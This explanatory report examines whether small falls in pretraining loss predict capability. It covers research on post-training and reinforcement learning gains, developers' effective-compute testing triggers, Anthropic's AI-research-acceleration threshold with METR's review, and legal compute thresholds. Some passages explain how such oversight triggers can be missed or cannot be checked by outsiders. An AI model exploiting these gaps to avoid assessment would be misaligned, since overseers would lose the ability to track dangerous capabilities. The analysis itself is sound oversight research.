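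The individual figures are rough. The definition assumes that developers split compute optimally between model size and training text, but GPT-3 had far more parameters than was optimal for its 300 billion training tokens. The two Chinchilla fits imply that a model with the optimal split could have matched GPT-3's loss with 30 to 60 percent of the compute, which would lower Toolformer's figure from 20 to between 6 and 12. The gains also vary widely between tasks. Solved examples gave only a factor of 2 on two other tests, and InstructGPT's training produced no gain on many language tests. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they checked more recent models.

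A gain can't be meaningfully calculated if the base model can't do the task at all, so the measure fails for the new abilities an evaluator would most want to know about. A later attempt to predict these gains, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, found too little data to do it well. It lists its reliance on an ill-defined "average task" as a weakness, and recommends directly testing how methods combine and how they affect dangerous capabilities. Multiplying the gains in the table together would be a mistake, since a verifier and step-by-step reasoning may correct many of the same errors.

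### What post-training can reach

A much larger collection of results suggests that base models' scores are a poor predictor of how well they can score after post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered about 5,000 existing evaluations and tested more than 2,000 further models, on six tests. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of post-trained models exceed. They did not use the single best score because it can be a fluke or a sign of cheating. For example, one version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 83 percent on a reasoning test where the next-best version scored 36 percent.

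This attainable score rose steadily with pretraining compute. Base models' own scores often didn't, and some base models did worse than others trained with less compute. Base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, but far below it on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. Post-training therefore seems to add little knowledge but to make models much better at using what they know.

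Attainable scores after post-training look steadier than base models' scores partly because of how the two are compared. Each base model reflects one developer's choices, while the attainable score draws on many post-trained versions, so a few badly trained ones do not pull it down. Zhang and colleagues also relate scores to compute rather than loss, and two base models with equal compute can have different losses.

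On four of the six tests, a curve fitted to one period's models also described the next period's well. Difficult mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score in mathematics rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Some of the gain in mathematics must come from pretraining, because developers trained the later models on much more text. But extra text should also help with knowledge questions like those in MMLU-Pro, so better post-training probably explains much of the larger rise in mathematics. Estimates of a later model's mathematical ability based on older models with the same loss would have been far too low.

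### When the model with the higher loss does better

The base model with the lower loss doesn't always end up ahead when both get the same post-training. The results above are compatible with it always doing so, but Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found exceptions in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They trained versions of OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters on 140 tokens per parameter, changing only the weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update. They then fine-tuned each version on worked solutions to six kinds of reasoning problem.

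With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the pretraining loss was 2.6088 nats. With 0.3 it was 2.6208, and with 1.0 it was 2.7064. After fine-tuning, both higher-loss models did noticeably better than the first, and the one trained with 0.3 did best. The 0.012-nat gap between the first two models is about the size of the running example and may partly be noise, but the 0.098-nat gap between the first and the last is much too large to be noise.

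Higher weight decay seems to make a model easier to retrain. In related models, it reduced overfitting to the training text and helped a simple classifier identify a passage's topic or mood from the model's activations, though this doesn't prove that either effect is why fine-tuning worked better. Overall, models with lower loss still tended to get better results, and for the study's largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the same weight decay was best before and after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that for very large models trained for a long time, a markedly lower loss may matter more than ease of retraining.

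Loss is a much better guide to capability when the difference in loss comes from scale. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human chess games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. Pretraining loss ranked the models in almost the same order as their final scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match exactly, rose from 0.93 with little reinforcement learning to 0.99 with the most. Loss predicted these scores better than it predicted scores before reinforcement learning.

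Their fitted law has two parts:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

RL is reinforcement learning, and g is the improvement from each tenfold increase in the compute used for it. Models that had trained on more games started ahead and, with a higher g, also improved faster. A small difference between two base models could therefore widen during reinforcement learning, at least until the test becomes too easy to separate them. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text. Each series used one kind of training data and a fixed recipe, the conditions under which loss also best predicts base models' test scores.

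### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, software checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If this only makes existing abilities more reliable, an evaluator could estimate its effect beforehand by sampling the base model many times.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models matched and then passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more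 of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. During one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that training narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model beat its base model however many attempts each had.

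The training method makes some narrowing likely. If training samples eight solutions per problem, a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has only an 8 percent chance of producing a success to learn from. At 0.1 percent, the chance is under 1 percent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training needs some added structure because the hardest problems provide no reward signal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems a model can no longer solve after training are mostly ones the base model rarely solved. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems preserved the rare solutions, so the narrowing is avoidable.

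In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k counts lucky answers, since a model that makes enough attempts will sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a post-trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

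They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding a model only for correct answers encourages correct reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, solutions with correct reasoning earn above-average rewards, and training makes them more common.

Luck can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one correct line of reasoning. Wen and colleagues, meanwhile, counted incomplete reasoning as wrong, which may penalise base models for skipping steps. Whether a correct answer should count without sound reasoning depends on the use. A lucky answer to a mathematics problem is worthless to someone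 who can't recognise it, but malicious code that works is harmful even if the model produced it by luck.

In chess, researchers can compute the probability that a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it often brought a correct move with a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened wrong moves. A few dozen attempts will usually find a move with a probability of 4 percent, but a puzzle that needs three such moves would take around 16,000 attempts on average. Training that makes several rare steps common can therefore produce a solution that nobody would have seen by sampling the base model, even if the base model could already produce each step.

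Several experiments have tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills:

- In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), it did so only when the model had first learned the component skills.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a stricter condition. Training on chains of three to five problems worked if the model had already seen chains of two, but brought no improvement if it had only learned the separate parts.
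- In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on basic skills helped little with a task that also required a skill the model had never practised.
- *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 low-level skills in agents that work through a computer's command line. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning stayed rare, and what changed was mainly how the agents chose and combined them.

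Combining existing skills in new ways can still give a model new abilities. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a number puzzle and found that reinforcement learning helped models with unfamiliar kinds of problem in ways that pass@k does not reveal. Overall, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning builds on what pretraining and fine-tuning supply, and that it can take a model well beyond what a practical number of samples from the base model would show. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether models given much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model, so their results don't set a limit for the leading developers' systems.

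### Exchanging training compute for thinking time

The table of compute-equivalent gains also shows how much training compute can be replaced by spending more compute on each answer. With step-by-step reasoning, using about 10 times the compute per answer improved results as much as using at least 9 times the training compute. With the verifier, 200 times the compute per answer was equivalent to at least 26 times the training compute. These figures come from models and methods of 2023 and earlier, and they apply only to the tests used.

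Whether the verifier or a larger model takes less compute depends on how many answers people want. Suppose a developer has trained a model on 300 billion tokens and can either add the verifier or train a model 26 times as large on the same text. Producing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. The verifier then takes less total compute until the system has submitted answers totalling about 130 billion tokens, or 260 million answers of 500 tokens each. A company with many customers might prefer the larger model. Someone with a single harmful project would never come near that number, and the verifier would also spare them a large training run.

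Thinking time also changes which base model a developer should train. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts k to the Hoffmann scaling law:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is a loss on a task, based on the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. With a fixed budget for answering, a smaller model gets more attempts. A budget that allows one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, allows ten by a model with 7 billion.

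Roberts and colleagues fitted this law, and another that predicts accuracy directly, to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. Both laws predicted that, for a given amount of training compute, much smaller models trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter would do better with repeated attempts. The team then trained such models and confirmed the prediction, including after fine-tuning, though only on simple tests. The usual ratio minimises pretraining loss, so the models that do better with repeated attempts have a higher loss.

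Reinforcement learning also takes compute away from pretraining. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning for a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew. Under the running example's scaling law, taking 32 percent of the compute away from pretraining raises a reducible loss of 0.20 by about 0.012 nats. A developer could therefore release a better system even though its base model's loss is more than 0.01 nats higher. This holds for success on the first attempt, but with 16 attempts, the larger chess models often gained more from extra pretraining.

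### What the gap between base models still predicts

A 0.01-nat drop in loss is most informative when the two models share their data, training settings and post-training, and differ only in scale. The base model with the lower loss will then probably lead to the better final system, and the difference may be larger after reinforcement learning than before it. If the developer also changed a setting such as weight decay, a gap of this size doesn't reliably show which model will be better. If the developer changed the post-training, the final systems could differ greatly even if the base models had the same loss.

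An evaluator can separate these effects by testing both base models with the same fine-tuning, tools and thinking time, which shows what the new base model contributes. Testing the new model with the best available post-training shows what people could do with it now, which is the more urgent question for misuse. Either result can become outdated, because new methods can improve a model after its release without changing its pretraining loss. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level of ability considered hazardous.

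## What triggers have developers and governments set, and how have they worked?

Thorough testing for dangerous abilities can take weeks, and developers change their models constantly. Developers who want safeguards in place early therefore have to decide in advance which changes require full testing. Three leading companies first based this decision on effective compute, so a small fall in loss could in principle trigger a round of tests. Governments instead chose training compute, which doesn't have to be inferred from loss.

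### A fourfold rise in effective compute

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) named several capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached one needed stronger safeguards. To decide when to check, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment. The new model needed its own full assessment if it was "notably more capable", which meant at least one of the following:

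- It did notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, defined as a rise of four times or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated since the last assessment.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time. If neither condition held and the officer had not ordered one, the policy required no further testing.

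In a footnote, Anthropic based effective compute on how much a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks, rather than on its average loss. It planned to track this improvement during pretraining, using a weighted collection of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method "an open research question" and said it might replace the metric.

Two other companies had similar rules. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

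The table shows how far the loss would have to fall to reach each multiple if we calculated effective compute from the average loss, using the running example's scaling law.

| Developer | Multiple | Fall from a reducible loss of 0.20 | Fall from a reducible loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 0.020 nats | 0.005 nats |
| Anthropic | 4 | 0.038 nats | 0.010 nats |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 0.048 nats | 0.012 nats |

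For the weaker pair of models, a fall of 0.01 nats would not trigger testing under any of these rules. For the stronger pair, it would be equivalent to 4.3 times the compute, enough for OpenAI's rule and just enough for Anthropic's. But under the original Chinchilla fit, the same fall is equivalent to only 1.5 times the compute, too little for any of the rules, and under the corrected fit it is equivalent to 7.7 times, enough for all of them. An outsider without the developer's series of similar models therefore could not check whether the company had followed its rule.

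The choice of weights can also determine whether a model reaches a trigger. Suppose a new model's improvement is worth 6 times the compute on coding and 2 times on science. Averaging the logarithms with equal weights gives a multiple of 3.5, below Anthropic's trigger. Giving coding two thirds of the weight raises it to 4.2, above the trigger.

Anthropic used elapsed time to account for elicitation gains because, as it acknowledged in the policy, it had no metric for them. Davidson and colleagues had found that most of the post-training methods they examined improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. One such method could therefore make a model much more capable a month after its last assessment, and the six-month condition would not require new tests for another five months.

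Anthropic had also fallen short in carrying out an earlier version of the policy during its first year, according to the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations left out basic elicitation methods such as best-of-n and step-by-step reasoning. The evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the required safety buffer, which was meant to allow a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous.

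The 2024 revision dropped that buffer because Anthropic could not confidently predict how much more scaling it would take for a model to reach a threshold. Du and colleagues' results show why this is hard, since scores that are all at chance can't be used to predict how quickly later scores will rise. The same revision lengthened the interval for elicitation gains from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test more often but less well.

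### From a multiple to a judgement

All three companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, and any update that brings unexpectedly large gains in capability. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a further assessment when a new version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

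Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. For models used only inside the company, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

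The policy gives no number for "significantly". This lets Anthropic consider everything it knows about a model, including what post-training has added and how well the model does on a single dangerous skill. It also makes the rule hard to enforce, because an outsider can't show that a model was significantly more capable if the company says it wasn't.

The new policy does put a number on one threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research itself. The concern is that faster research would produce better models, which would speed up research further, so that other dangerous abilities arrived before anyone had prepared for them. A model could reach the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company could also reach it through a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires two conditions:

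- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research is responsible for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

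Anthropic uses an example in effective compute to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. If compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which squares the yearly factor to 81.

Under the running example's scaling law, those factors would have the following effects on the loss.

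| Progress in one year | Effective scale-up | Reducible loss, starting from 0.20 | Reducible loss, starting from 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 times | 0.143 | 0.036 |
| Doubled | 81 times | 0.102 | 0.025 |

For the stronger pair, the difference between a normal year and a doubled one is only about 0.01 nats. If a company crossed this threshold, an outsider who saw only its models' losses might not notice.

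Anthropic has revised the definition repeatedly. The first version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in overall capabilities. The July version added that the threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, because a steady trend would not suggest a runaway process. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

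The other companies describe similar thresholds with different amounts of acceleration. At OpenAI's highest level for AI self-improvement, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts several months. Google DeepMind's framework refers to progress substantially faster than historical rates.

### Indices built from many benchmarks

To tell whether progress has doubled, a company needs a measure of overall capability that stays comparable for years. Loss doesn't serve well, because the training data change and because post-training adds so much. Any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks with a method called item response theory. The method comes from educational testing, where different students may sit different exams. It assumes that a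 model's expected score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer fits all these numbers at once to a large table of results. Most of the table can be empty, because a model's scores on a few benchmarks of known difficulty are enough to estimate its capability, and the difficulty of a new benchmark can be estimated from the scores of models whose capability is known.

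The curve has the same S shape as the one Bhagia and colleagues used to relate accuracy to loss, so it also flattens near the top. With a = 1, a model that matches a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and a model one unit better scores 73 percent. But a model three units above the benchmark scores 95 percent, and one four units above scores 98 percent. A few faulty questions could hide that three-point difference, so old benchmarks give only a rough estimate of a new model's capability.

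Even with suitable benchmarks, the estimates are uncertain. In the index's published table, Epoch AI scores the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 and the October version at 134.3. The range for the October version, 129.9 to 138.7, is about twice as wide as the 4.3-point gain.

An index measures what a model can do after post-training and with extra thinking time, and researchers can calculate it even for models whose developers keep their losses secret. However, neither a point on the index nor a nat of loss represents a fixed amount of capability. If a point near the top represents more improvement than a point lower down, capability is accelerating even when the index rises at a steady rate. One dangerous skill can also improve suddenly while a general index rises smoothly, just as it can while average loss falls smoothly.

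### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic completed its first assessment under the new policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as significantly more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on the automated research tasks that had helped rule out dangerous acceleration in earlier models. Those tasks could no longer help rule it out, so Anthropic looked at the trend in its models' capabilities instead.

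Anthropic made its own version of Epoch AI's index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because few models and benchmarks appear in both the internal and public data. The company plotted the scores of its best models against time, fitted one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean the index was rising twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

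The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models was the breakpoint. Anthropic acknowledges that the error bars for Mythos Preview are quite large, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change its score. The short time span also makes the slope more sensitive to errors in the score. If the index normally rises by one point a month and the new model arrives two months after the breakpoint, a two-point error in the model's score would either double the measured slope or reduce it to zero.

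Anthropic took the bend seriously but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, for four reasons:

- Interviews with the people involved traced the identifiable gains to human research, done without significant help from AI. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but it kept the details confidential.
- The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed. If AI had caused it, earlier models would have been responsible, and the new model's own effect on research was still to come.
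- Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, on (geometric) average. Research also requires compute to test ideas at scale, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.
- When Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own, the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind.

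If the rate of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles it, then a fourfold gain multiplies it by about 1.3. This is well short of the threshold, but the estimate depends on staff members' impressions and on Anthropic's unpublished estimates of how much research output matters. The argument about timing is sound within its limits, but it also means that a trend in released models will reveal a dangerous acceleration only after it has begun.

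Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's daily experience of the model, which did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

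Other explanations didn't involve faster research. If Mythos Preview was simply much larger than the Opus models, it could be above the trend without changing it. Anthropic's reliance on internal benchmarks could also have exaggerated the gain, if its researchers had used some of those benchmarks to guide their work. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, returned to the earlier trend, as one would expect after a one-off jump. This didn't settle whether the jump was a one-off, because Anthropic's trend line includes only models that advance the frontier, and a weaker model released after Mythos Preview doesn't show that the frontier has slowed.

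The trend also had little to do with the most important decision about the model, which was Anthropic's choice to withhold Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill in cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test built from the same flaws, on a version of Firefox without some of its defences, Mythos Preview did so reliably. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. Anthropic says its scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. Direct tests of cybersecurity skill revealed the danger, which neither a compute multiple nor an index of average capability would have identified.

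### METR's assessment and Anthropic's determination

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's February risk report in May and did not think the evidence on automated research adequately supported the report's conclusion. METR's objections included the small size and vague questions of a staff survey, and the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers.

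From August to October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

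In the central estimate, Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year, then a ratio of 1.9 corresponds to growth of about 65-fold a year. The corresponding interval is 27-fold to 470-fold, which includes the 81-fold threshold. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

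Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because human advances could have started an acceleration that AI later sustained. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which is evidence that larger models don't explain the whole acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further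 acceleration over the next year.

The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the matter.

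METR also questioned what Anthropic had told the public earlier. Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

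The day after METR published its findings, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. On November 10, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

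METR relied mainly on progress that had already happened, while Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the system card concerns a single model and the determination concerns the company's research as a whole.

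The ratio of 1.9 is too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 2. The policy is also stricter than METR's comparison, because it requires doubling the fastest extended rate from before AI made significant contributions. If progress was unusually slow between March 2024 and October 2025, which METR lists as a possible source of error, the ratio overstates the acceleration. But the threshold is supposed to give early warning, and waiting for a measurement clearly above 2 would have defeated that purpose.

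Under the July policy, crossing this threshold means that any risk report with significant redactions must go to at least one outside reviewer, who sees a version without most of those redactions and publishes comments. Anthropic does not have to stop training. It does promise to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

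### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have used a simpler trigger, the amount of compute used in training. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 17 times the compute used for Chinchilla. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

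California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish certain information about a new model before releasing it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold.

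These laws set their thresholds by training compute, which has clear advantages over loss as a simple way to select models for closer examination. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, so regulators can be notified before the model exists. The calculation doesn't depend on a tokenizer, a test text or an estimated loss floor, and a developer can't lower the result by choosing convenient benchmarks. A compute threshold also exempts small developers and academic researchers, who can't afford runs of that size.

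Compute is a much worse measure of danger. Under the running example's scaling law, models trained with 0.9 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would differ by only 0.006 nats at a reducible loss of 0.20, but California's law would apply only to the larger one. A small model trained on far more text than is optimal can use more than five times the compute that a better-proportioned model would need for the same loss. Compute also doesn't measure how much of the training text was about virology.

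Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold every year. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, then after two years a training run of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP will match one that used to take 10^26. Models trained with just under the legal limit will keep getting more capable until someone lowers it.

The legal definitions cover some of what happens after pretraining. California counts the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. Neither counts the compute used to produce each answer for a user, so a model below the threshold could still become much more capable after release.

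These weaknesses matter less if the threshold is only a first filter. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, including its benchmark results, parameter count and number of users. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may change the threshold as technology develops. California's law requires a state agency to review its definitions each year and recommend updates.

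### No duty to disclose loss

None of these laws requires a developer to disclose its model's loss. The AI Act requires developers to document training compute, model design and evaluation results, and to give this documentation to regulators on request. The California and New York laws focus on safety frameworks, risk assessment summaries and incident reports. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to using loss. It included a plan to track performance on weighted datasets during pretraining, but no commitment to publish the results.

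Developers have a commercial reason to keep a model's loss private, because a competitor who knew both the loss and the training compute could estimate how efficient the developer's methods were. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, among other material, from METR's assessment. A regulator could still receive such figures in confidence. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. If that access included the probabilities the model gives to each token, the Commission could itself measure the loss on text it chose.
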